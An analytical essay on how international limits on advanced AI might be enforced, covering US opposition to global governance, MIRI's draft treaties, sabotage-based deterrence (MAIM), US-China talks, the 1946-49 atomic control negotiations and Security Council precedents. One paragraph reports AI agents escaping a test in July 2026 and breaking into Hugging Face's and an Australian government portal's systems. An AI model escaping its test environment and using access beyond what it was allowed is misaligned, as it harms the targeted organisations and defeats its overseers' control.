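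Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same meeting that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". His main argument was about accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, and he advised other governments to do the same. Voters who dislike a national AI law can replace the legislators who passed it, but they have no comparable power over the director of an international agency or a council where their country has one vote in fifteen.

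The argument is strongest against the powers a treaty delegates. Most democracies would need their legislature's approval to join, so the original limits would have some democratic consent. Later changes to the ceiling, which both MIRI drafts leave to the agency's head and a council, would have much less consent. An American who objected to a change could vote only against the president whose delegate sat on that council.

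Kratsios also argues that central control would slow the spread of a useful technology. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he described sovereignty as owning and using the best available AI to benefit one's own people, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was promoting American AI exports at the time, so his idea of sovereignty also suited American companies.

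National governments can enforce rules on companies within their reach. In June 2026, government action took two of America's most capable AI models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, also favours using national and European law, though it wants much tougher enforcement than the White House does. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In his view, prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless development (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

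But the June shutdown also shows a weakness in the argument from accountability. Users all over the world lost access to the models, and only Americans could vote for or against the government responsible. Likewise, if an American company lost control of a superintelligence, Kenyans would be in as much danger as Americans but would have had no say in the rules. Congress also cannot regulate a laboratory in China. National laws can limit AI worldwide only if every country able to build the most capable systems adopts similar limits, and no government can be sure that the others will.

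The American government is not asking other countries to adopt such limits. Kratsios saw no reason to pause development, and President Trump told the General Assembly a day earlier that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". (His administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) The speeches are therefore better evidence of what the United States would refuse to join than of how it would enforce a limit it supported.

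### The danger of a world authority

Another objection, which applies even if the danger from AI is real, is that a body strong enough to coerce the United States and China could coerce anyone, with nobody able to coerce it. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation of free states to keep the peace, warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that merging states under one power would produce a soulless despotism.

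The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why such a despotism might last. Totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had to compete with freer countries, whose wealth and example undermined them. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

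The International Superintelligence Agency in MIRI's September draft would depend on its members for money and force, so it would be nothing like a world government. A remote off switch for chips, which the November draft allows for, could be more dangerous, because whoever captured it could do great damage to a modern economy without troops. The danger would be greater still if an agency alone could build advanced AI, because whoever controlled the agency would have both the technology and the authority to stop anyone else from catching up.

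Leaving AI to states carries its own risk of tyranny. A government that built a superintelligence before its rivals, and kept control of it, might be able to dominate the world without any treaty. The fear of world tyranny is therefore a better argument for keeping an enforcement body's powers narrow than for having no body. It also gives some support to a veto, since rival powers that can each block a decision are unlikely to agree to oppress everyone. Two of them might still agree to oppress the rest.

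### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain the leading powers without any authority above them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die, so other states would have reason to sabotage the project either way.

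They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. A state that feared a rival's project could respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. Spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run.
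3. Attack the data centre's cooling or power supply openly through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects this treatment should see little point in racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states keep the standoff stable by making these steps known in advance, building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to be reassured. This is in effect MIRI's protective action without the treaty, so there is no council for a bloc to capture and no judge that a great power has to accept.

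Three RAND analysts argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on an estimate of what its rival is about to build.

Sabotage may also cost its target too little to deter it. Suppose a government values success at V, the project costs C, and an attack that stops the project does further damage L. The government should give up only if the chance of being stopped, s, is high enough:

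s > (V − C)/(V + L)

Suppose success is worth 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage does no further damage, the chance of it has to exceed 90% to deter the project. If an attack also does damage worth 100, a chance above 45% is enough. Harsher responses therefore deter better, but they are also more likely to start a war.

Published criticism has focused on detection, red lines and escalation. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

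The RAND analysts doubted that a state could judge how close its rival was to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and many employees, and that intelligence services are good at penetrating companies. This is convincing for the largest sites, which Scher and colleagues also expect to be easy to find. It is less convincing for a better training method, which a few researchers could keep secret and which satellite photographs would not show. Poor security makes a laboratory easier for rivals to watch, but it also helps criminals and terrorists steal the laboratory's models.

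Enforcing red lines is difficult because states must decide when to attack. The most important warning sign in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI that improves AI with little human help, because progress could then accelerate suddenly. But a company can hand its research over to machines gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which it crosses the line. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's November agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs lines that states can recognise early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact line and that governments can clarify their limits by talking to each other. That may be enough to make a government cautious, but a treaty ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP would be much clearer. An agreement on limits could therefore make deterrence work better even if no agency enforced it.

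Escalation is the most serious problem. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so a government may dismiss the threat as a bluff and be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that states have milder options than bombing. They also defend MAIM by comparing it with the alternatives, since an unrestrained race would be dangerous too and a treaty is of little use if nobody can verify it.

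But even a cyberattack could be misread, because AI systems now carry out cyberattacks that no government ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal. If escaped American agents damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether Washington had begun a campaign of sabotage.

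### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a small step towards reducing that risk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments' descriptions are almost identical, except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue".

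In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

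None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would continue, and that the US Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit. A warning channel would be useful under any of the three positions on enforcement, but probably most useful under deterrence, where states have no inspectors or council to establish what happened before they respond.

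### What other governments have asked for

Many governments want more international oversight of AI than the United States does, but their main proposals in 2025 and 2026 did not include a power to punish. The 22 leaders who launched the Finnish-led call on 21 September 2026 represented 20 countries and the European Commission, but no permanent member of the Security Council. Besides standards and verification, they wanted a new institution to convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to the text released by the President of the Republic of Finland. They did not specify what the states could then do. They also did not set any thresholds or create a compulsory testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

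The initiators also left the form of the institution open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer something like the IAEA within the United Nations but did not want governments to reject the idea merely because of the UN's name, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take it up. The choice of forum would affect who could block the institution, because China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the G7.

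Nine states, including France and the United Kingdom, and nine companies signed a later declaration in Paris on 9 November. The developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, and the signatories agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. "Competent national authorities" would set or recognise the safety standards, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, and the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

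Bessent joined the Paris meeting remotely, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but the United States did not sign. The signatories wanted countries to coordinate, but they left it to national authorities to make companies comply. On enforcement, at least, they were closer to Kratsios than their calls for common action might suggest.

China supports international institutions more openly. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Its purposes would include coordinating rules and helping poorer countries benefit from AI. That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that China wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination with the United States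 to keep AI under human control.

China could support an institution without accepting orders from it. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese government called for respect for national sovereignty and declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. An equal ceiling for every country might be compatible with those principles, but a council that could send inspectors into China against its will would be much harder to reconcile with them. A central role for the United Nations would also leave China with most of its control over coercion, because it could still veto sanctions in the Security Council.

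The United States and China therefore disagree more about institutions than about enforcement. The United States objects even to dialogue that moves towards global governance, while China wants an organisation for cooperation but has not offered to let it enforce limits on China. UN officials have also tried to separate cooperation from enforcement. In 2025 Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, responded to American criticism by saying that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would only provide places for them to cooperate.

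An institution without enforcement powers could still help states enforce limits. If it published trustworthy measurements of large training runs, governments deciding whether to withhold chips would not have to rely on a rival's intelligence agencies. But it would perform only part of detection, the first step of enforcement, and each government would still decide for itself whether there had been a breach and how to respond.

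### Impartiality and the weak

States that enforce limits themselves have a stake in the cases they judge, and a government that answers to its own voters has little reason to treat an ally's breach as severely as an enemy's. If inspectors found that the United Kingdom and Iran had each exceeded MIRI's proposed ceiling by a factor of ten, the United States might well sabotage the Iranian project but would probably settle the British breach in private.

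Two hostile powers might still enforce the limits roughly evenly against each other. If the United States and China can each credibly threaten the other's projects, both have reason to stay within the limits, even though neither cares about fairness. This only works if they have similar power to hurt each other. Bessent has said that China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Washington can slow Chinese projects by withholding chips, while Beijing may have to rely on riskier methods. The balance also would not protect other countries, since the two powers could tolerate each other's breaches and still punish a smaller country for the same conduct.

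If deterrence worked, a state too weak to deter anyone would be safer from a superintelligence without paying for spies or weapons. But it would have no influence over where the great powers drew their red lines. If one of them falsely accused it, no agency would check the evidence and no council would review an attack afterwards. It could complain to the Security Council, where the attacker might hold a veto.

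Some weaker states could apply pressure in other ways. The Netherlands has its chipmaking machines, and a large market such as the European Union could fine foreign companies or exclude their products. Smaller countries could pool their influence in a middle-power coalition. A poor country with no chip industry and a small market could contribute little beyond its vote and support.

Having no enforcement body gives a small country one legal advantage. MIRI's September draft includes a promise not to treat measured attacks as aggression. Without that promise, the UN Charter's ordinary ban on force would apply, and a great power that bombed a small country's data centre could not cite a treaty in its defence. The ban might not prevent the attack, but other governments would have clearer grounds to condemn it and help the victim.

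## The atomic energy talks of 1946 to 1949

Starting in June 1946, the members of the United Nations spent more than three years negotiating over an international body to control atomic energy. At the start, only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote. The two governments disagreed about the veto from the first week. Their talks are probably the closest precedent for judging whether a great power will accept enforcement it cannot block.

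The talks took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. The commission could only recommend a plan to the Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it.

### Early warning in the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American position began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. He relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of their report, which the State Department released in March 1946.

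The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could stop a government from secretly turning a power programme into a weapons programme. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Countries could still run power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons.

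The report contained no penalties. As Wu explains in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants regarded sanctions as a political matter on which technical advisers should not comment. They did expect a violation to lead to war, and one of them imagined how it might happen. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize one of the authority's plants and expel its international staff. The expulsion alerts the other members, who go to war with conventional weapons during the year or so Ruritania needs to build a bomb. The consultants did not discuss who would decide on the war or organise it.

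The consultants also wanted the authority's plants spread among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would have a decisive lead. This would have protected states against a hostile majority without giving any of them a veto.

The weak point was the length of the warning. Denaturing turned out to be technically impossible, so a government that seized fuel might have needed much less than a year to build a bomb.

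### Baruch's punishment clause

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. He estimated that it would give three months to a year, and he expected better technology to shorten that time. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," and that no veto should protect them.

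A later American memorandum listed the offences that would count as serious, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully obstructing its work. The Security Council would decide how to respond, but no permanent member could veto the decision. Baruch's delegation argued that this left the UN Charter intact, because states would accept the exception freely when they signed the treaty.

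The memorandum suggested a second way around the veto. The treaty could widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter to include some of the preparations for an atomic attack. States could then respond to those preparations in self-defence. MIRI's September 2025 draft uses the same article for much the same purpose.

Baruch's clause reversed American policy. During the Charter negotiations, American officials had looked for a formula that would let the Security Council override a single permanent member. They gave up because their government would not let other countries order American troops into battle, and they did not expect Congress to agree either. By 1946 the United States had less to fear from giving up its veto over atomic violations, since it could expect to win the votes.

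Many of Baruch's colleagues thought the clause was a mistake. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they considered politically unworkable at the time. Among the military chiefs Baruch consulted, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or that other countries would accept them, while General Carl Spaatz supported them.

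Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would already have collapsed. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added in September 1946 that the other signatories could then take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, whether or not the Council had voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with these critics and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

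That is convincing for an open attempt to build bombs but less so for smaller violations. If a government had turned away an inspector or run an unlicensed laboratory, few countries would have gone to war over it, and an official ruling could have helped them agree on sanctions. A ruling would also have mattered to the accused. The Soviet Union's veto could not stop an American attack, but it could deny the attack the authority of the United Nations.

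### Gromyko's counter-proposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the sequence of the American one. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, and within three months of its taking effect they would destroy any existing weapons, which only the United States had. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply to the whole arrangement.

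Critics complained that this left every government to police itself. Gromyko replied on 31 July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the press report *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past). But the Soviet Union would have vetoed any sanctions against itself. The United States would not destroy its bombs until someone could check that other countries were not building their own. Historians generally think that Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda.

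Gromyko would not compromise on the veto. In July he said it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to abandon the unanimity of the permanent members.

The Soviet government became more open to inspection in late 1946. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet side seemed to oppose any kind of verification. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes what followed, using cables from Stalin's files. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

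### The votes Moscow could count on

At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report that closely followed Baruch's plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report stated that no government could use a veto to obstruct inspections or to escape the consequences of a wilful violation. But the Security Council still had to act on the report, and the Soviet Union could veto it there.

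The Soviet Union had few reliable supporters in any of the bodies that dealt with the plan:

| Body | Members | Votes Moscow could usually expect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, December 1946 | 12 | 2 (Soviet Union, Poland) |
| Security Council, February 1947 | 11 | 2 (Soviet Union, Poland) |
| Security Council, 1948 | 11 | 2 (Soviet Union, Soviet Ukraine) |
| General Assembly, November 1948 | 58 | 6 (the above, with Soviet Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia) |

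Security Council decisions then required seven votes. To block one without its veto, the Soviet Union would have had to persuade three more members to withhold their support, and most of the others were American allies or close partners.

Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the new control agency would have "a majority on whose benevolent attitude towards the Soviet Union" the Soviet people could not count, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He also said his government could not let the agency, which would own or license atomic plants, interfere in a country's economic life. A hostile majority could have held back Soviet industry without accusing the Soviet Union of a violation.

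In 1947 the Soviet Union offered one concession on voting, proposing that the control agency carry out inspections under rules allowing majority decisions "in appropriate cases". This might have let a majority send inspectors while the veto still applied to punishment. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, thought the Americans should have asked which cases the Soviets had in mind. The Americans instead held to their original proposal, so nobody found out whether the offer was serious.

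In May 1948 the commission reported a stalemate. The United States took the majority plan to the General Assembly, which endorsed it that November by 40 votes to 6. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate "through the voting majority on which they could always count", in the words of a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. He also offered to let the ban and the control system take effect at the same time. This was a real change from Gromyko's plan, but the two sides still disagreed about what the control system would do and who would run it.

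The Assembly's vote was not binding. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, much earlier than most American officials had expected, and the talks stopped in November.

### Why the talks failed

The evidence that the veto caused the failure comes mostly from what Soviet delegates said in public. Bechhoefer believed that Moscow saw Baruch's clause as an attack on the great-power unity on which the post-war order was supposed to rest. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. That would suggest the clause did harm, but Baruch had made other changes too, and nobody tested how far the earlier interest went.

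Soviet delegates also gave other reasons. They said they abstained in December 1946 because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*. Gromyko began his attack on the plan in February 1947 by making the same complaint and objecting to the American monopoly, according to the record of the Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947).

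The evidence for the order of disarmament is stronger, because both governments treated it as vital to their security. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed how much uranium the Soviet Union had. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only when the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Wallace complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, before it decided whether to go on playing. The first detailed criticism of the plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, was also about this order.

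The Americans had reason to give up the bomb last. They had sent most of their army home while the Soviet Union had kept a large one, so giving it up early would have left them weaker. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could no longer arm.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have abandoned the process halfway without losing much. The voting rule would have made the Soviet position worse, because under the majority plan the Atomic Energy Commission would have decided when each stage was complete, and its usual majority could have postponed American disarmament for years. A Soviet veto would not have solved that problem, because it could only have stopped the commission from declaring a stage complete, not forced it to do so.

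Inspection was a third obstacle. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions work inside the Soviet Union, partly because he feared their reports might help an enemy choose targets. He had some grounds for this fear. Several American generals, including Spaatz, favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviets would accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on their nuclear plants. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have been thorough enough for Washington without Moscow seeing them as a threat to its survival. Stalin did approve an inspection offer in November 1946, but this is weak evidence against their view because he could have vetoed action on anything the inspectors found.

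The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the treaty said. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The cables show that Stalin and Molotov chose their public positions carefully, but Holloway does not conclude from this that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

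This evidence isn't conclusive. Gromyko was writing long afterwards, and a government can start a weapons programme as insurance and later trade it away. Historians also know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. But Stalin's determination to have the bomb, unlike the dispute over the veto, would explain a Soviet refusal under any voting rule.

The American government was not negotiating wholeheartedly either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 it had lost whatever hope it had for international control and continued the talks for propaganda. They call the talks' failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to produce it.

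Dropping the veto clause would almost certainly not have produced an agreement. The two sides would still have disagreed over who should disarm first, and Stalin would probably have kept building his bomb. Dropping it might have allowed a smaller bargain on majority voting for inspections, and the United States would have given up little if Wallace was right. Moscow would also have lost a respectable public reason for refusing.

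The talks show that a state expecting to lose votes will fight hard over the voting rules, but not that it would reject an otherwise acceptable agreement for that reason alone. Stalin never had such an agreement to consider. The United States insisted on a veto when other countries might have sent its troops to war, and offered to give up the veto when it expected to be in the majority. Both governments already knew which side of the vote they would be on, unlike the states in Maggi and Morelli's model.

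### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind, but they warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case. They think it is more useful to study how governments reasoned.

The balance of votes has changed most. In 1948 the American-backed plan won the support of 40 of the 58 UN members, or 69%. The chemical weapons measure that Russia opposed in the OPCW passed with the support of only 42% of the members, which suggests that neither the United States nor China could now rely on a permanent majority. China would be less isolated than the Soviet Union was, and the United States would have more reason to fear being outvoted. The American government's present hostility to any global authority over AI is consistent with such a fear.

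The order of disarmament should be easier to settle for AI than it was for atomic weapons in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two sides might have reached a balanced bargain then if they had been equally strong. The United States and China both develop advanced AI, and under MIRI's drafts the same limit on training would apply to both from the start. But a freeze preserves the leader's advantage. American companies could keep running many of the models they already had, on more and better chips than Chinese companies can buy. Beijing might object to that much as Moscow objected to disarming in stages.

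Because MIRI's drafts allow attacks without a vote, a government that expected false accusations could fear, as Stalin did, that declaring its sites would give others a list of targets, in this case chip clusters. The risk is smaller now, because satellites can already find the biggest data centres.

Early warning would be less useful for AI than the Acheson-Lilienthal report hoped it would be for bombs. The report counted on about a year between the seizure of a plant and a serious threat, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could exceed MIRI's training ceiling in about 12 days. Exceeding the ceiling would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, and assembling the chips would take longer than the training. Even so, Baruch's argument that there would be no time for debate applies better to AI than it did to the bomb.

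Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences that make AI harder to control:

- Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology.
- Other countries can detect a nuclear test from outside, and controlling nuclear materials disrupts less of the economy.
- A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.
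- Hiroshima had shown everyone what atomic bombs could do. The dangers of AI depend more on theory and can sound fantastic.

Hiroshima and the war help explain why governments took such radical proposals seriously in 1946. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether the world is now in "September 1945, for AI", aware of a threat but unsure what it means. The comparison may be too gloomy about relations between great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

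Gromyko's economic objection, however, would be much stronger today. In 1947 he was defending a civilian atomic industry that barely existed. AI already earns large sums and ordinary businesses use it, so an agency that licensed it could seriously damage a country's economy by refusing or delaying permission. MIRI's November draft would give American and Chinese inspectors that kind of power over medium-sized training runs everywhere. A state that expected to be outvoted would have less to fear from an agency that only enforced one fixed ceiling, but nobody could then lower the ceiling as training methods improved.

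## How the Security Council has bargained over enforcement

The atomic energy talks never produced an agency, so they cannot show what a great power does after others enforce a decision that it dislikes. The Security Council's record offers some evidence. Since 1950 its members have several times authorised force or restored sanctions without the full support of the permanent five, and each time someone had to get past the veto. These were the main votes to authorise force:

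| Decision | For–against–abstaining | Permanent members not in favour | Who led the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, resolution 83 (June 1950) | 7–1–0 | Soviet Union (absent) | United States |
| Iraq, resolution 678 (November 1990) | 12–2–1 | China | United States |
| Libya, resolution 1973 (March 2011) | 10–0–5 | China, Russia | NATO, after an American start |
| Haiti, resolution 2793 (September 2025) | 12–0–3 | China, Russia | A group of partner states |
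| Gaza, resolution 2803 (November 2025) | 13–0–2 | China, Russia | A board chaired by President Trump |

### Korea and the Soviet boycott

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, its main backer, the Soviet Union, was not at the Security Council to veto a response. It had boycotted meetings since January because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war and fleeing to Taiwan. On 27 June the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The resolution got seven votes, the minimum needed at the time. Yugoslavia voted against it, and Egypt and India did not take part in the vote.

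The United States did not have to offer Moscow anything, and it hardly needed the vote, because President Truman had already ordered American ships and aircraft into action. The vote mainly helped him find allies, and fifteen other countries eventually sent combat troops.

In July 1950 the Council asked the countries sending forces to defend South Korea to put them under American command, and it let Truman choose the commander. He chose General Douglas MacArthur, whose troops fought under the UN flag but who took his orders from Washington. That autumn they advanced deep into the North, after the General Assembly had recommended steps towards a unified Korea. China's new communist government saw a hostile army approaching its border and sent in its own troops. The fighting ended in 1953 with the front line close to the original border between North and South.

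The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August 1950 but could not undo the authorisation, because the United States could veto any attempt to cancel it. Moscow called the decisions illegal and never repeated the boycott. Stalin told Czechoslovakia's president that he had kept his delegate away on purpose so the Americans would get stuck in Korea, but he wrote this in late August and may have been covering a blunder.

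Treaty drafters can't rely on a rival being absent, but they can decide what effect an absence has. A permanent member of the Security Council can't use its veto while it stays away, so it has a strong reason to attend. Under the quorum rule in MIRI's September 2025 draft, a boycott would be a much more effective way to block a decision.

### What the General Assembly can and cannot order

After the Soviet delegate returned, the United States and its allies turned to the General Assembly, where they had a large majority. In November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter in an emergency session within 24 hours. Either a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council (seven in 1950) can call the session. No permanent member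 can veto the call because it is a procedural step.

The General Assembly decides questions of peace and security by a two-thirds majority of members voting. It can find that a state has committed aggression and recommend sanctions or even force. It can set up an inquiry, or send peacekeepers to a country that consents. But it cannot oblige any government to impose sanctions or supply troops. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that only the Security Council can order coercive action against a state.

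In 1956 the General Assembly used the Uniting for Peace procedure against Britain and France, which had both sponsored the resolution that created it. The two had joined Israel in attacking Egypt and had vetoed the Council's attempts to stop them. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and British and French troops left Egypt before the end of the year. They left more because of financial pressure than because of the vote. The United States had refused to support the pound during a run on it, and Britain could not afford to continue.

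Nobody had similar leverage over Russia in 2022. After Russia vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that it withdraw, but Russia kept fighting. Western governments and their allies imposed sanctions under their own laws, while China and India did not.

If the Security Council could not act on a breach by an AI power, the General Assembly could still condemn the breach, but the effect would depend on which states were willing to apply pressure. The United States could withhold chips from China, and China showed in 2025 that it could hurt American manufacturers by restricting rare-earth exports.

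### Votes for sale over Iraq

In November 1990, the United States asked the Council to authorise a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Soviet Union and China were both present and could veto the resolution, so the American Secretary of State, James Baker, had to win their consent. In his memoir *The Politics of Diplomacy* (1995), he described the work as "cajoling, extracting, threatening and occasionally buying votes".

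The Soviet Union, which was running out of money, voted for Resolution 678 after Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered it loans of about $4 billion. It also got a softer text, which authorised "all necessary means" instead of mentioning force outright and gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait.

China abstained. It wanted to end the isolation that had followed its killing of protesters in 1989, and President Bush received its foreign minister at the White House the day after the vote. Within about a week, the World Bank approved a loan of roughly $114 million to China. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one.

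Yemen and Cuba voted against the resolution. Cuba received no American aid, but Yemen did. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that he had just cast his most expensive vote ever, and the United States cut aid to Yemen usually put at about $70 million.

The American general Norman Schwarzkopf led the coalition, and a Saudi general commanded the Arab forces alongside him. The Council asked only to be kept informed. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February and stopped well short of Baghdad, so it stayed roughly within its mandate.

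The 1990 authorisation, however, had no end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited it, together with later resolutions, as legal grounds for invading Iraq. China, which had let the authorisation pass by abstaining, rejected that reading, as did France and Russia. But the three could not have repealed the authorisation, because the United States or Britain could have vetoed the repeal.

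Bribery can still produce the right decision. Iraq had plainly invaded Kuwait, and most governments would have condemned it without being paid. But a body whose members sell their votes will act when a rich state wants it to, which is a form of capture. In an AI agreement, the payment might also undermine the agreement itself. If the United States let China import more advanced chips in return for abstaining on a violation elsewhere, it would add to the computing power that the agreement was meant to control.

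### Libya in 2011

The Council adopted resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against him. Russia and China had no strong ally to protect in Libya, and the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone made a veto awkward. Both abstained, as did Brazil, India and Germany. There is little sign of payments like those of 1990. The doubters settled for limits in the text, including a ban on a foreign occupation force.

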